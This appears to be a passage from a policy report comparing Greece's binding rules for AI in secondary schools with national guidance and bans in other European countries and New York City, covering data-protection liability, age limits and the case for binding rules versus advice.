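The education ministry is the data controller, so it would normally have to pay any GDPR fine for an unlawful AI system, not the school. Greek law caps fines on public bodies at €10 million. In 2024 the data protection authority fined the interior ministry €400,000 after a file with the email addresses of Greek voters abroad leaked. It also fined Anna-Michelle Asimakopoulou, a member of the European Parliament who had sent those voters campaign emails, €40,000. An employee doesn't usually become a controller just by doing her job badly, but someone who takes data for her own purposes can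 be fined personally.

A fine on a ministry moves money from one part of the state to another, so it probably deters less than a fine on a company. The authority can also order a ministry to stop using a system, which may matter more to schools. People harmed by a breach can claim compensation, including for distress.

The AI Act sets its own fines, but each country decides how far they apply to public bodies. The Greek bill to apply the Act includes a chapter on the national authorities that would enforce it. Until the high-risk duties start in December 2027, the Act's fines will matter to schools mainly if someone uses a banned system, such as software that infers students' emotions from their faces.

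Harsh punishment would make the coordinator's work harder, because she will learn of most mistakes only if colleagues tell her. A teacher who has pasted a class's marks into an AI tool and expects a reprimand has good reason to keep quiet, and the ministry then can't ask the company to delete the marks.

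## Binding rules or guidance: Greece beside other school systems

An AI-use coordinator in Greece can tell a colleague that the rules forbid a particular use of AI, while a teacher in a similar role in Denmark or Croatia could often say only that the authorities advise against it or that the school has its own rule.

### What a teacher risks by ignoring each

Suppose a literature teacher lets her students use a chatbot to write most of an essay at home, because she thinks they will learn from reading a good one.

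A binding rule comes from a body with the legal power to impose duties. In Greece, one such rule says AI may not produce an assignment to a significant extent. A teacher whose plan allows this breaks the rule, and her employer could discipline her even if the students learned a great deal.

Official guidance is advice from a ministry or public agency. Croatia's guidelines recommend AI only where it clearly adds educational value, and a teacher there could argue that her essay exercise does. Ignoring the guidelines isn't in itself an offence, but her head teacher could still ask her to explain, and a parent who complained could cite them as evidence of what a careful teacher would have done.

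Some guidance explains law that is binding anyway. The Danish education ministry's 2025 guidance on lawful use, *Vejledning om lovlig brug af kunstig intelligens for uddannelsesinstitutionerne*, sets out seven steps, from listing AI systems to training staff, to help schools meet their duties under the GDPR and the AI Act. If a Danish teacher pastes a student's diagnosis into a free chatbot, she may well put her school in breach of the GDPR, whether or not the guidance is binding. The Danish ministry assumes that the school is the data controller, so the school would have to answer for the mistake, whereas in Greece the education ministry would.

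A school's own policy can bind its staff and students, but a teacher at another school may be free to do the opposite. In a January 2026 supplement to its guidance, Denmark's Ministry of Children and Education (Børne- og Undervisningsministeriet) told school managers to set clear rules and make sure every teacher knows them. It cited a survey for Microsoft Denmark in which seven in ten employees used AI tools that their employer hadn't officially provided. The survey covered Danish workplaces in general, and Microsoft sells tools that employers could provide instead.

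Advice can become binding if a local body adopts it. In August 2026 Norway's education minister, Kari Nessa Nordtun, asked municipalities and schools to ban AI glasses in their rules of conduct, according to Digi.no's *Kunnskapsministeren ber skoler forby KI-briller* (2026) ("Education minister asks schools to ban AI glasses"). Her request is not binding, so the glasses are banned only where a municipality or school has made that rule.

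### Was Greece first?

Carassava writes in *Greece First in EU to Bind AI in Classrooms by Law* that Greece became the first EU member state with a binding legal framework for AI in secondary schools, but gives no source for "first". In *Digital Guardrails*, Carassava is more cautious and describes Zacharaki as positioning Greece among the first European nations to codify AI ethics in schools.

Every EU country already had binding law that applied to AI in schools. The GDPR had applied since 2018, and the AI Act's ban on inferring students' emotions since February 2025. The claim is therefore wrong if taken literally, and makes sense only if it refers to national rules.

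At least five other EU countries had published national rules or guidance before May 2026. The Danish guidance mostly explains EU law. Cyprus's education ministry issued a policy text in October 2025, with guidelines and recommendations for teachers, students and parents in primary and secondary schools. The parts addressed to schools are advice, but a Cypriot head teacher could hardly ignore the text, because the minister, Athina Michaelidou, described it as the basic framework for the ministry's AI policy. The ministry says it will keep updating the text.

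Lithuania's guidelines, published in January 2026, help schools write their own AI rules but do not require them to, according to the Ministry of Education, Science and Sport's *Guidelines on the use of AI have been developed* (2026). Under the guidelines, the head approves a list of permitted tools, which may not include any that recognise emotions or track people biometrically. Staff and students keep names, addresses and the school's name out of AI tools. In the same announcement, the ministry said it was renewing software licences for 330,000 pupils and adding access to Microsoft's Copilot Chat. Lithuania was therefore making a chatbot available to far more students than the Greek pilot, under voluntary guidelines.

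Croatia's academic and research network published guidelines for primary and secondary schools in February 2026. According to Cedefop, they keep the final evaluation of students under the teacher's control, much as the Greek rules do. They also list early warning systems on students' progress as a benefit of AI, but the Greek ban on profiles would probably rule such systems out. The guidelines call on policymakers to provide a regulatory framework, which strongly suggests that they are not binding themselves.

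Italy is the closest comparison to Greece. *Before New York City, Norway had already banned AI in schools* (Lahiri, 2026, for Euronews) reports that Italy's Law 132/2025 has required parental consent for children under 14 to use AI since October 2025. The requirement took effect seven months before the Greek decision, and a law passed by parliament ranks higher than a decision by two ministers. It also covers most students in Italian lower secondary schools, who are about 11 to 14. But it isn't specific to schools, and it doesn't specify what students may hand in or who marks their work. Italy's education ministry separately adopted guidelines on AI in schools by decree in August 2025, so it is arguable whether a text can be guidance in content and binding in form.

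Greece appears to be the first EU country to adopt binding national rules written specifically for AI in secondary schools and covering teaching, students' work, assessment and personal data together. This is uncertain because nobody seems to have checked all 27 countries. In Germany, for example, 16 states are responsible for education, and any of them could have issued a binding instruction earlier without attracting much attention abroad. It is safe to say, as the minister did, that Greece was one of the first.

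### Where younger children face stricter limits

Norway's policy on AI in primary schools is advisory, although it has been described as a ban. The government asked the education directorate to issue national recommendations, according to Digi.no's *Klar beskjed fra regjeringen* ("Clear message from the government"). Reuters' *Norway imposes near ban on AI in elementary school* (2026) reported a near ban in June 2026, and Lahiri later wrote that Norway had banned generative AI in primary schools nationwide.

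The government wanted three tiers of AI use, based on grade. Pupils in grades 1 to 7 should mostly have no access to AI. In grades 8 to 10, schools can introduce it gradually and carefully, once teachers know enough about it. Students in upper secondary school should learn to use it well, to prepare for further study and work. Pupils of any age who need AI-based tools for particular reasons can keep using them.

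Some Norwegians thought this went too far, while others thought it didn't go far enough. The head of the largest teachers' union welcomed clearer national guidelines but thought removing access for all primary pupils was very intrusive. Ola Svenneby, a Conservative politician, called the government surprisingly passive because parliament had already voted unanimously in May for clear guidelines adapted to students' age. The proposal behind that vote, set out in Stortinget's *Innst. 268 S (2025–2026)*, also included a secure browser in every school for written assessments.

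New York City Public Schools went further, barring software with generative AI for students from preschool to eighth grade in the 2026–27 school year, which affects roughly 600,000 children. High school students take two 45-minute lessons on how AI works and how to use it responsibly. Lahiri reports that some can also join one of five approved pilots, which are capped at 50,000 students overall and five classes per school. Pilot students use the tools only briefly. Those using Quill, a writing tool, do one activity of 10 to 15 minutes a week.

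Teachers in New York may plan lessons with AI, but they may not use it to grade, monitor behaviour or decide whether a student moves up a year. This is stricter than the Greek rule, which, on the most likely reading, lets AI suggest a mark as long as the teacher decides the final mark.

Denmark followed on 25 November with new guidelines for the *grundskole*, its combined primary and lower secondary school. Teaching should normally not use generative AI, and pupils should start using it no earlier than seventh grade, and only if it helps them learn the subject. B.T.'s *Minister* (2026) says this is not a general ban. Denmark thus advises schools on everyday use, but in August it made the oral defence of certain large assignments compulsory.

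These policies are easier to compare by year of birth because children start school at different ages. The table shows where a child would normally be in school in 2026–27.

| Born in | Greece | Norway | Denmark | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Year 5 of primary: no national AI rules for schools | Grade 5: mostly no access | Grade 4: learns about AI without using it | Grade 5: no use |
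| 2014 | Year 1 of gymnasio: optional, supervised use | Grade 7: mostly no access | Grade 6: learns about AI without using it | Grade 7: no use |
| 2013 | Year 2 of gymnasio: optional, supervised use | Grade 8: gradual, careful use | Grade 7: use if it helps learning | Grade 8: no use |
| 2010 | Year 2 of lykeio: optional, supervised use | Upper secondary: learns to use AI well | Usually upper secondary, outside the new guidelines | Grade 11: AI lessons and limited use |

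A first-year gymnasio student can therefore use a chatbot in class at an age when the other three would mostly keep it from her. The ministries' summary of the Greek rules mentions no difference in how 12-year-olds and 18-year-olds are treated.

### What Greece's secondary-only rules leave uncovered

The other three systems are strictest with children of primary age, but Greece has no AI rules for primary schools. If a teacher asks a class of ten-year-olds to write stories with a chatbot, the decision gives the children no right to refuse. It doesn't require her to read the stories before an AI system marks them, and her school has no coordinator she could ask. The GDPR still protects the children's data, and the AI Act bans the worst systems.

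The gap matters even if small children shouldn't be using AI, because having no rule permits its use, and young children in comparable countries do use these tools. In a survey from autumn 2025, 65% of heads of Norwegian primary schools said that their pupils used AI. In Denmark, 20% of fourth-grade teachers use generative AI with their pupils. The two Greek primary teachers whom *Efimerida ton Syntakton* interviewed had both come across it in pupils' work.

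The Greek rules may also lack an exception for students who need AI tools. New York exempts assistive technology from its moratorium, and Norway lets pupils keep the AI tools they need. The Greek ministries don't mention anything similar in their summary. Both of the other policies are stricter than Greece's, so such an exception would hardly weaken the Greek rules.

### What the EU advises

The EU can't write rules like these for schools. Its treaties let it support national education policy but bar it from harmonising countries' education laws. It can regulate AI products and personal data, but can only advise on teaching.

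On 11 May, the day Zacharaki presented the Greek rules, she and the other ministers approved conclusions on teachers in the era of AI. Much of the Council's 66-point text agrees with the Greek decision: AI should support teachers without replacing them, and young learners shouldn't use screens and AI tools excessively or without a purpose.

Other passages fit Greek practice less well. The ministers called it vital to reduce dependence on AI tools developed outside Europe, including in education, while 20 Greek schools were trying out an OpenAI product. They asked governments to involve teachers in creating and evaluating AI initiatives, but critics of the Greek pilot complained that nobody had consulted teachers. The ministers also wanted to spare individual teachers an undue burden, which an unpaid coordinator might face. The conclusions aren't binding, so a Greek teacher can quote them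 to the ministry but can't enforce them.

The conclusions also list assessment that tracks each student's progress and identifies gaps early as a possible benefit of AI. Greece's minister endorsed this use in Brussels, but Greece's ban on profiles, read strictly, rules it out.

The European Commission offers more practical help. It published ethical guidelines on AI and data for teachers in 2022 and updated them in 2026 because AI use had grown and the EU had passed the AI Act. The new version contains classroom scenarios, questions for teachers to ask before they use a tool, explanations of the two EU laws and a glossary. It is mainly for primary and secondary teachers, so it and eTwinning's draft guide are among the closest things to official advice that Greek primary teachers have.

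#### A certificate at 15

Euronews reported that in November the EU announced it had begun work on a certificate of AI competence for 15-year-old students, to start in the 2027–28 school year. The certificate will need an agreed standard, and a likely candidate is the AI literacy framework for primary and secondary education that the OECD was developing. In May the ministers asked the Commission to help complete the framework.

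In Greece, students turn 15 around the move from gymnasio to lykeio. If the certificate tests how well students write prompts, those who have used their right to decline AI would be at a disadvantage. A test could avoid this by giving every student the same printed chatbot answer and asking what is wrong with it, who might be harmed by relying on it and how to check it. Greek schools would also have to teach the subject to everyone, including students whose teachers have chosen not to use AI. The right to decline covers using the tools, and reading it as a right not to learn about them would be odd.

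### The case for binding rules

People who favour binding rules can point out that many schools write none of their own. When Lithuania's ministry surveyed schools before publishing its guidelines, about 4% had a policy on AI and 65% saw a need for one. Denmark already had national recommendations when, in November 2026, 29% of its school heads said their school had common guidelines. According to Eurydice, the EU's information network on education systems, the recommendations included discussing with pupils when they may use generative AI and informing parents. In schools without common guidelines, a pupil's protection depends on which teacher she has.

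A binding rule removes this difference on paper. Greece has no public count of schools that have named a coordinator or of teachers who have stopped entering names, so it is unknown whether the rule removes the difference in practice. The protection is also equal only among public secondary schools.

A rule's clarity comes from its wording, not its legal force, so clarity is a weaker argument for binding rules than it seems. "No names, no photographs" would be just as clear if it were only advice, and "to a significant extent" is vague even though it is binding. A Lithuanian teacher whose school has adopted the optional list of permitted tools can quickly check whether she may use an app, while a Greek coordinator may have no list to consult.

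EU law also leaves a gap for national rules to fill. The Next Web's *New York bans AI in primary school, three months after Norway did* points out that the AI Act's high-risk rules cover AI that institutions use on pupils, such as exam monitoring, but not the chatbot that writes a pupil's essay. The distinction is less clear for tutoring programs, which pupils use themselves but which can also evaluate them and steer what they learn. But the article's point holds for an ordinary chatbot used to write an essay, so a country that wants a binding limit on that use has to write its own.

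### The case for guidance

The usual argument for guidance is that AI changes too fast for fixed rules, and New York is the obvious example. The city blocked ChatGPT on school networks in January 2023 and lifted the block that May. Education Week (2023) reported that many American districts had by then moved on from what Krueger, of the school technology association CoSN, called a "rush to ban AI". In September 2026, under a new mayor and chancellor, New York changed its policy again, which Education Week (2026) called "yet another about-face". The article quoted Jean-Claude Brizard, who heads the education nonprofit Digital Promise, as saying that the change felt like a "knee-jerk reaction" to fears about AI.

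New York's reversals, however, had as much to do with politics as with technology, and they show that an authority can change a binding policy within months. The Greek ministers can also do this, because they don't need a vote in parliament. Italy would find it harder to change its law. Guidance also goes out of date. The Danish ministry's 2025 text gives August 2026 as the start of the AI Act's high-risk duties in education, but the EU has since moved the start to December 2027. A school that relied on the old date would have prepared too early, which does little harm, but other outdated guidance might do more.

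Rules that depend on identifying AI systems are hard to apply when software changes. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, finds that it is very difficult for districts to ban a technology that companies are building into a wide range of digital tools. New York has to switch off AI functions in more than 38 classroom programs it had already approved. A Greek school would have the same difficulty if an update added a writing assistant to its word processor, because the rules require a risk assessment before an AI system goes into use. A rule about conduct, such as not entering a student's photograph, would still apply after the update without being changed.

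The better argument for guidance is that a teacher who knows the class and the task can often distinguish between uses of AI that a national rule can't easily separate. The evidence on learning is mixed, as Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) notes, and students use the same tools in different ways. In the Danish survey, 44% of pupils in sixth and eighth grade used AI for schoolwork. Of these, 70% used it to have something explained and 23% to get an answer without doing the exercise.

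A teacher's judgement is only as good as her knowledge, which is presumably why Norway wants teachers to learn about AI before their students in grades 8 to 10 get access to it. *Kunstig intelligens i skolen* ("Artificial intelligence in school"), a report for Norway's education directorate (Marti, Rønning and Johansen, 2026), found that knowledge of how schools use AI in practice is still limited.

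### What would settle the argument

Neither side can point to a study showing that students learn more, or that less of their data leaks, under binding rules than under guidance. New York has promised to study the technology's effects for a year, and a coalition of parents, students, educators and experts is due to recommend policies in April 2027. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, thinks a year is too short and wants companies to prove that their products are safe and effective. The study's design is also a problem, because a moratorium that covers every child up to eighth grade leaves no similar children in the same schools for comparison.

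Greece could run a better test cheaply if it extended its rules to primary schools. The ministry could start with half the regions, chosen at random, and survey teachers everywhere before the change and a year later. If teachers in the first half became much less likely to enter pupils' names into chatbots and teachers in the other half didn't, the binding rule would have made a difference. The survey would have to be anonymous, since teachers who reported entering names would otherwise be admitting to a breach of the GDPR.

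Until someone does this, the case for binding rules is strongest where a mistake can seriously harm a student and the right answer doesn't depend on the subject, as with personal data, deepfakes and unreviewed marks. How much help a student may have with an essay depends on what the essay is for, so advice with worked examples would be more suitable than a binding rule. The Greek ministers have made both kinds of rule binding, but they could publish examples for each subject and keep them up to date, as Cyprus intends to do with its whole text.
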